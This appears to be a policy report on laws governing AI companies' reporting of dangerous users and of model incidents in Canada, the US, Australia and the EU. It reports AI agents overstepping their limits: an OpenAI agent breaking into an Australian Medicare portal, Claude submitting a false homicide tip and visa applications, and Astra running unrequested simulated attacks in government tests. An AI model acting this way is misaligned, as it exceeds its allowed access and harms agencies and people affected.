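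The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search even if the government didn't order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that regulations allowed but did not require railways to carry out, because the government had strongly encouraged the tests. Courts have generally not treated internet companies as state agents when they scan for child abuse images, because the companies choose to scan for their own business reasons. Large fines for missing a dangerous user would weaken the argument that companies search by choice.

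The law also limits what police can do with a company's report. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known child abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. An officer then looked at the files without a warrant. The federal appeals court covering California ruled this an illegal search because the officer had seen more than Google had. Police are less likely to conduct an illegal search if an AI company's staff read the messages before sending them, which is another reason not to forward automated flags directly.

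Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms raises a similar issue. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a Winnipeg bus station found marijuana in a locker, and police then opened the locker without a warrant. The Supreme Court found that the guards would have searched in the same way without any involvement by the state, so the Charter didn't apply to their search. The police search did violate the Charter, and the court excluded the drugs. Canadian judges have some discretion over whether to exclude evidence.

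These rules mainly affect trials. Police who visit a man and persuade him to give up his guns may have prevented an attack, even if a court later excludes what he typed as evidence. Police may also be able to act without a warrant in an emergency. The constitutional problem is therefore a strong argument against compulsory scanning, but a weaker one against requiring a company to report a specific threat that its staff have already read.

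### American laws on chatbots and suicide

No American federal law appears to require an AI company to report a user who threatens violence. States have gone further on suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm and to publish its details. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, rather than the police, how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

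The law requires a company to disclose its protocol and how often it applies it, without giving the state anyone's conversations. A legislature could require the same for threats against others by changing what the protocol covers and who receives the figures. Referrals to a crisis line are easier to count than calls to the police, though, because the chatbot makes the referrals automatically, while staff decide whether to call the police.

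### The chatbots that Bill C-34 covers

Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act, would create a Digital Safety Act for social media, chatbots and some other online services. It defines a chatbot service as an AI system that communicates over the internet, is open to the public in Canada, answers in a human-like, conversational way, and generates responses that nobody has fully written in advance. The definition covers only systems that people can use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy.

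ChatGPT and Claude clearly meet most of this definition, according to the law firm Osler's analysis, *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* It is less certain whether they meet the part about relationships. But the system only has to be "capable of" such use, so a company probably couldn't escape the definition by marketing its product as an office assistant. A tool that only a company's own staff can use would likely fall outside the definition, as would the open-weight models that Hadley described to the Southport Inquiry.

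The duties would apply to chatbots that fit the definition and have at least a minimum number of users, which the cabinet would set. The cabinet could also add a smaller service if it posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Character.AI or a start-up's chatbot could therefore come under the law even with far fewer users than ChatGPT.

### When a user talks about killing someone

Under the bill, chatbot operators have a "duty to act responsibly", which mostly concerns the chatbot's answers. They must reduce the risk that the chatbot produces harmful content, such as incitement to violence. They must also reduce the risk that it behaves in harmful ways, for example by posing as a human, using emotional manipulation to keep someone attached, or encouraging acts that could kill.

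Under Section 51, if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available. Someone who typed what Zhou typed would be directed to such a service, but the section doesn't require the operator to tell the police, the intended victim or even its own staff.

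An operator can't interrupt such a conversation unless its software recognises the intention. Yet under section 12, the Act doesn't require operators to "proactively search" their services for harmful content. The two sections can both apply, because a private statement of intent isn't necessarily "harmful content" as the bill defines it, and the software has to process every message anyway to answer it. But the lack of a general duty to search makes less difference for chatbots than it may seem to. The bill also exempts private messaging on social media, but not chatbot conversations.

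The bill could also lead chatbots to interrupt novelists. Its main duty for social media has an exception for measures that would unreasonably limit users' expression. The chatbot duties have no such exception, although the regulator must consider freedom of expression when it writes regulations and guidelines.

The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Charter Statement tabled on 19 October, lists rights the bill may engage. They include the right against unreasonable search (section 8), freedom of expression, liberty, equality and the rights of people charged with offences. According to the statement, a law authorizing a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. The department describes such statements as legal information, not as opinions on whether a bill is constitutional.

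The risk under section 8 of the Charter is probably small if software interrupts a conversation and nobody else sees it. It grows if the company keeps the resulting alert and sends the conversation to the police. A defence lawyer could argue that the state had required the detection and encouraged the report. OpenAI could answer that it was scanning for violence and calling the police long before the bill, so it would have done the same anyway, as the guards did in *Buhay*. That answer wouldn't help a start-up that began scanning only because the new law required it.

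### Guidelines for calling the RCMP

Section 17 of the bill requires the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when chatbot operators "should" notify the RCMP about a dangerous user, what information they should provide and how. The bill doesn't require operators to notify the police.

The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is low because the company needs only grounds to *suspect* a *risk*, and the danger needn't be imminent. The commission could still set a higher threshold when it describes the circumstances that warrant a call. It must first consult the RCMP and the federal privacy commissioner, and if it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why to the privacy commissioner.

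A company that ignored the guidelines wouldn't break the law, because the bill's penalties apply only to breaches of the Act, its regulations and the commission's orders. Eby would get the national standard he asked for, but not the consequences for companies that miss it.

The guidelines could still change what companies do. If OpenAI had decided against a referral that the guidelines recommended, a victim's lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. Reviewers who wanted to call the police could also show their managers an official standard. But the bill doesn't give companies that follow the guidelines the special protection American banks have against lawsuits over mistaken reports.

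Section 52 could make the position less clear. It requires operators to adopt any measures that the commission's regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill, and that wording might be broad enough to include calling the police. But a court would have good reason to reject a regulation that required such calls, because the bill treats police notification separately, as a matter for guidelines, and orders a later review to recommend whether it should become compulsory. That review must begin within three years of the relevant section coming into force and also assess how well companies' existing measures get warnings to the police.

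### What the safety plans would show

Each operator would have to submit a digital safety plan to the commission and publish a version of it. Canadian Heritage promised in the news release accompanying the bill, *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026), that chatbot services would have to "be transparent in terms of their reporting thresholds in crisis situations", and section 58 partly achieves this.

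| Information about referrals | Plan for the commission | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and processes for notifying police | Required, "if any" exist | Required, unless confidential or likely to prejudice an investigation |
| Number of notifications | Required | Required, unless likely to prejudice an investigation |
| Police forces notified | Required | Required, unless likely to prejudice an investigation |
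| Circumstances of each notification | Required | Forbidden |
| Automated flags, bans, response times and false alarms | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |

The words "if any" matter because a company isn't obliged to have criteria for calling the police. One that never considered when to call them could truthfully report that it had no criteria. A smaller competitor of OpenAI might do this, but OpenAI couldn't, since it has already told Canada about its criteria.

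The exception for confidential information could also make the public version much less useful. It lets an operator leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial or technical information that the operator consistently treats as confidential. OpenAI could argue that its unpublished "structured criteria" qualify, and the bill doesn't expressly prevent an operator from arguing the same about a plain description of who decides. An amendment requiring every operator to publish a general description of its threshold, even if it withheld the details, would solve most of this problem.

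The commission would still learn much more than Solomon did from O'Leary's letter. It would receive the criteria, a count, the names of the police forces and the circumstances of each case, without personal information. A list that named the RCMP separately from the FBI would also give Canada a better idea of how many warnings reached its own police directly, but not of how many users were Canadian.

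The commission could add false alarms and response times by regulation, but the bill does not set up a general system for police to report what they found.

### The commission's powers and penalties

The Digital Safety Commission would have three to five full-time members. It could summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and demand documents, so unlike Solomon, it wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. Inspectors could require anyone holding relevant information to provide it, and could enter a workplace with a warrant or the occupant's consent. If the commission had reasonable grounds to believe that an operator was breaking the Act, it could order changes and have the Federal Court enforce them.

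The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of C$20 billion, that is C$600 million. Each further day a violation continues can count as a separate violation. Disobeying an order or misleading the commission can lead to a criminal fine of up to C$20 million or 5 percent of revenue, whichever is greater. A company that can show it took proper care has a defence.

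Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and the threat of large penalties will make AI companies too cautious as intermediaries between users and the police. This overstates the bill's direct effect on police reports, because failing to make one isn't a violation. The argument is stronger for section 51, since a company could face a penalty if its chatbot kept talking to someone who had announced a killing. Companies will probably interrupt more conversations as a result, and those that fear criticism may also make more police reports.

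The bill would also let an employee send information about an operator to the commission and ask it to keep their identity confidential. This could have mattered in 2025, when some of OpenAI's staff disagreed with its leaders about the Texas teenager and Van Rootselaar. But only "a person in Canada" could submit this information. Read literally, that would exclude a reviewer in San Francisco, who is much more likely than a Canadian employee to know about such a case.

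If a company gave the commission designated trade secrets or users' chatbot conversations, the commission would normally have to keep them confidential, and courts generally couldn't admit them as evidence. The commission could still disclose them in the public interest. These protections would partly ease a company's fear that candour with the regulator would help people suing it.

A companion bill, C-36, would give the same commission powers to enforce privacy law against businesses, according to Mondaq's *Regulations Rule In The Realm Of Privacy*. One body would both recommend when companies should disclose conversations to the police and regulate how they handle personal information. It might weigh public safety and privacy more consistently than separate regulators would, or it might favour whichever the public was angrier about at the time.

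### The bill in December 2026

Bill C-34 was not yet law in early December. The House of Commons heritage committee began hearing witnesses in November and had one day of public testimony left before it turned to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Culture minister Marc Miller told reporters on 1 December that he was open to "reasonable" changes, Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports. The governing Liberals have a majority, so he can largely decide which amendments pass. The bill must then pass the House and the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026).

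Most of the public argument has been about other parts of the bill, especially its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hateful content. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, also told the committee that the bill leaves many issues to future regulations. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step on chatbots but said its effectiveness would depend on how officials worked out the details.

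Those details will take time. Mondaq's *Bill C-34* counts more than 30 areas in which the commission could make regulations, and the government must first appoint the commission's members. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited government estimates that the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin issuing rules or guidance. If the bill took effect in mid-2027 and the commission needed 18 months, companies would have no official guidelines on calling the RCMP until about the end of 2028. The review of whether to make those calls compulsory might not begin until mid-2030.

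## Disclosure rules for dangerous models and AI incidents

Governments have been quicker to make disclosure rules for dangerous models than for dangerous users. California already requires large AI developers to publish how they decide that a model has become dangerous and to report certain serious incidents to the state. These rules would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, but they are the best guide to what AI companies disclose when the law requires it.

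### From a capability threshold to a response

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the safeguards a model must have when it reaches each capability threshold. In the April 2025 edition, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised safeguards before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it also promised safeguards during development, because such a model could do damage before release.

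OpenAI first applied the higher threshold in 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model was Critical, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run of that training. The run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities.

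The threshold had visible consequences, unlike OpenAI's referral test in June 2025. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough to go ahead. Outsiders can check part of that work by testing the model themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute did before the release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

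### California, New York, Illinois and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards follow and how they respond to incidents. Each company sets its own thresholds but must follow its published framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

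The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is similarly narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or after the developer loses control of the model. Only one kind of incident requires no harm, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic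 risk.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A user's threat to kill someone doesn't trigger the 24-hour rule, even though its wording closely resembles OpenAI's standard for referring users, because the threat isn't a critical safety incident.

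New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, partly by using revenue to define a large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That period starts when the developer has determined that the incident occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that is still investigating could therefore argue that the 72 hours have not started.

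Illinois dealt with that problem in SB 315, enacted in the summer of 2026. Its 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer can still argue about when its belief became reasonable, but its internal messages would be evidence against it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

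| Law | Deadline for a serious incident | Who receives the report | Outside checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in urgent cases | The company must describe how it uses outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
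| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The code expects outside evaluators in most cases | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

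The American fines are tiny for these companies. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, while 3 percent of its revenue is about eleven days' worth. The state laws probably work more through embarrassment and the evidence they create for other lawsuits than through the fines.

Only Illinois requires a regular audit. New York dropped a similar requirement and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois auditor must say whether the developer substantially complied with the law and explain every deviation, according to Skadden. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

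Law firms disagree about how much of the audit the public will see. Skadden describes a redacted copy with a summary, while Crowell & Moring mentions only a "high-level summary". Sources also differ on when the law's duties start. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists incident reporting from January 2027 and audits from January 2028, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 for the main duties as a whole.

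### What the public doesn't get to see

Much of what companies report under these laws goes to officials in confidence. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries or the reports of critical safety incidents through a public records request. From January 2027 the office will produce a yearly report with anonymized totals, so Californians may learn how many incidents occurred without learning which companies were responsible.

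SB 53 is stricter about the documents that companies have to publish. A developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers can then at least tell that something was removed. The developer must also keep the full text for five years.

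The European Commission can request more information than a company has chosen to file. It gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026 and sent binding requests for information the same month. It can fine a company for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer, even if the company has broken no other rule.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The United States has no federal law that generally requires an AI company to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour, according to a September explainer carried by CNA. Other laws apply only in certain circumstances. A publicly listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. A company that sees something alarming in a test, with no leak and no loss to investors, may have no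 clear duty to tell anyone.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". Nobody can take a company to court for breaking them.

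Five days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will review how agencies learn about AI breaches and has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

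In September 2026, OpenAI notified the Australian government of a breach through a process the company had designed itself. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

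| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
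| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Still, 29 days passed between 12 August, at the latest, and the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said that "our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff chose the inbox because they had seen a technical problem and wanted to tell their technical counterparts.

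No law appears to have set OpenAI a deadline for reporting the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australian privacy law requires organizations to give notice when personal data they hold is exposed, but that requirement doesn't cover a company whose software broke into someone else's computer. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect.

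California's had, but the breach doesn't seem to fit its definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got around a website's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI in the way the statute describes. The EU's code comes closest, since it includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. But a break-in at an Australian statistics portal probably wouldn't count as serious, and the report would have gone to Brussels anyway.

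If the breach had counted, and assuming OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August. Either would have required OpenAI to report sooner than it did, but wouldn't have shortened the roughly eight weeks in which OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. A reporting deadline also needs a duty to look for incidents, and OpenAI itself has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored training in real time and had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

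The Australian side was slow too, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of OpenAI's email until about nine days after it was sent. OpenAI had promised Canada direct police contacts six months earlier, so it should have known that a warning sent to a public inbox can get lost.

On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all the recommendations of a government review and said the country would require AI companies to report breaches and misaligned behaviour. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, is more cautious. It says the review recommended that the government *consider* compulsory reporting by set deadlines, along with a possible criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures against harm.

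### Anthropic's disclosure of October

Three days after the Sydney hearing, Anthropic published a report on four types of unintended behaviour by Claude, some of it on websites of American federal, state and local agencies. The best-documented case involved the police. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

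Nobody at Anthropic decided to send the tip, so it wasn't a referral. The site marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

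MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, adds that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. Anthropic's report didn't name the organizations involved, and the company said some of them had asked not to be named. It notified each agency and wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a law required the disclosure. On the day the disclosure appeared, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring companies to notify affected parties. Eight days later, Clayton said his task force was considering mandatory reporting. The officials were probably describing a demand that companies would think it unwise to refuse, much like Solomon's "summons".

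American politicians have also begun to ask for companies' internal rules. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its earlier security incidents, Congressman Greg Casar requested the protocols for when staff must escalate an incident to the company's leaders and report it to the government. Solomon made the same request of OpenAI in February, but about users rather than incidents.

### Which rules would suit dangerous users

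Legislators could borrow SB 53's main idea almost unchanged. California lets a company choose its own thresholds but lists ten topics that its framework must cover, and penalizes the company for not following it. A law on dangerous users could require companies to state who decides on a referral, who may overrule them, how quickly they must act and what happens to old cases when the criteria change. Under such a law, OpenAI could keep "imminent and credible risk" as its test, but it would have had to publish its reasons when it loosened the criteria for meeting it. The required topics would have to be specific to stop companies from writing rules too vague to break.

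The redaction rule would also carry over easily. OpenAI could withhold its classifiers' settings as long as it said so and explained why.

The starting point of a deadline matters even more for reports about users than for reports about models. The deadline would never have started for Van Rootselaar under New York's approach, because OpenAI's leaders determined that her case did not meet the test. Under Illinois' approach, a regulator could have asked whether what a dozen employees had read was enough for a reasonable belief. But 72 hours is far too long when a user says he will shoot a woman tonight, so the limit would have to depend on the threat.

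SB 53 also protects employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents. One teenager who may attack a school is not a catastrophic risk under the statute. Even if these provisions had been in force in June 2025, they would therefore have given little help to a reviewer who thought OpenAI was making a terrible mistake. New York's attorney general has since invited employees of AI companies to report unsafe conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq. Reviewers would need a similar channel that could receive a user's messages without exposing those messages any further.

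Audits are harder to apply to decisions about reporting users. After Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read transcripts and question employees, who could share confidential information. Sharing records of a model's test runs reveals little about users. But an auditor checking whether OpenAI was right not to report certain users would have to read their private conversations, including those of people who were just frightened, angry or imaginative.

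Software could do some of that work. In August OpenAI previewed a system for business customers that looks for patterns of serious abuse without showing the content to OpenAI's staff, then discards the data and keeps only a narrow record of what it found. An auditor could use something like it to count how many dismissed cases mentioned a weapon and a named person. Someone would still have to read the cases to judge whether the users meant what they wrote.

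An auditor of referrals also can't check a company's judgment of a user by repeating a test. If the British institute doubts OpenAI's rating of Astra, it can run the model a thousand times and publish the percentages. Nobody can measure how often Van Rootselaar, starting from June 2025, would go on to attack a school, and a percentage for one person would mean little even if they could.

When a model has broken into a government website, telling the agency is simple, because the agency needs to fix the vulnerability and the model has no privacy to lose. Warning a person threatened by a user is harder, because it reveals what the user wrote in private.

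Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". That is sound advice for software incidents, because an agency that receives an unnecessary notice loses some hours checking its logs. Following the same advice for users would mean sending police the conversations of people whom reviewers had not finished assessing.
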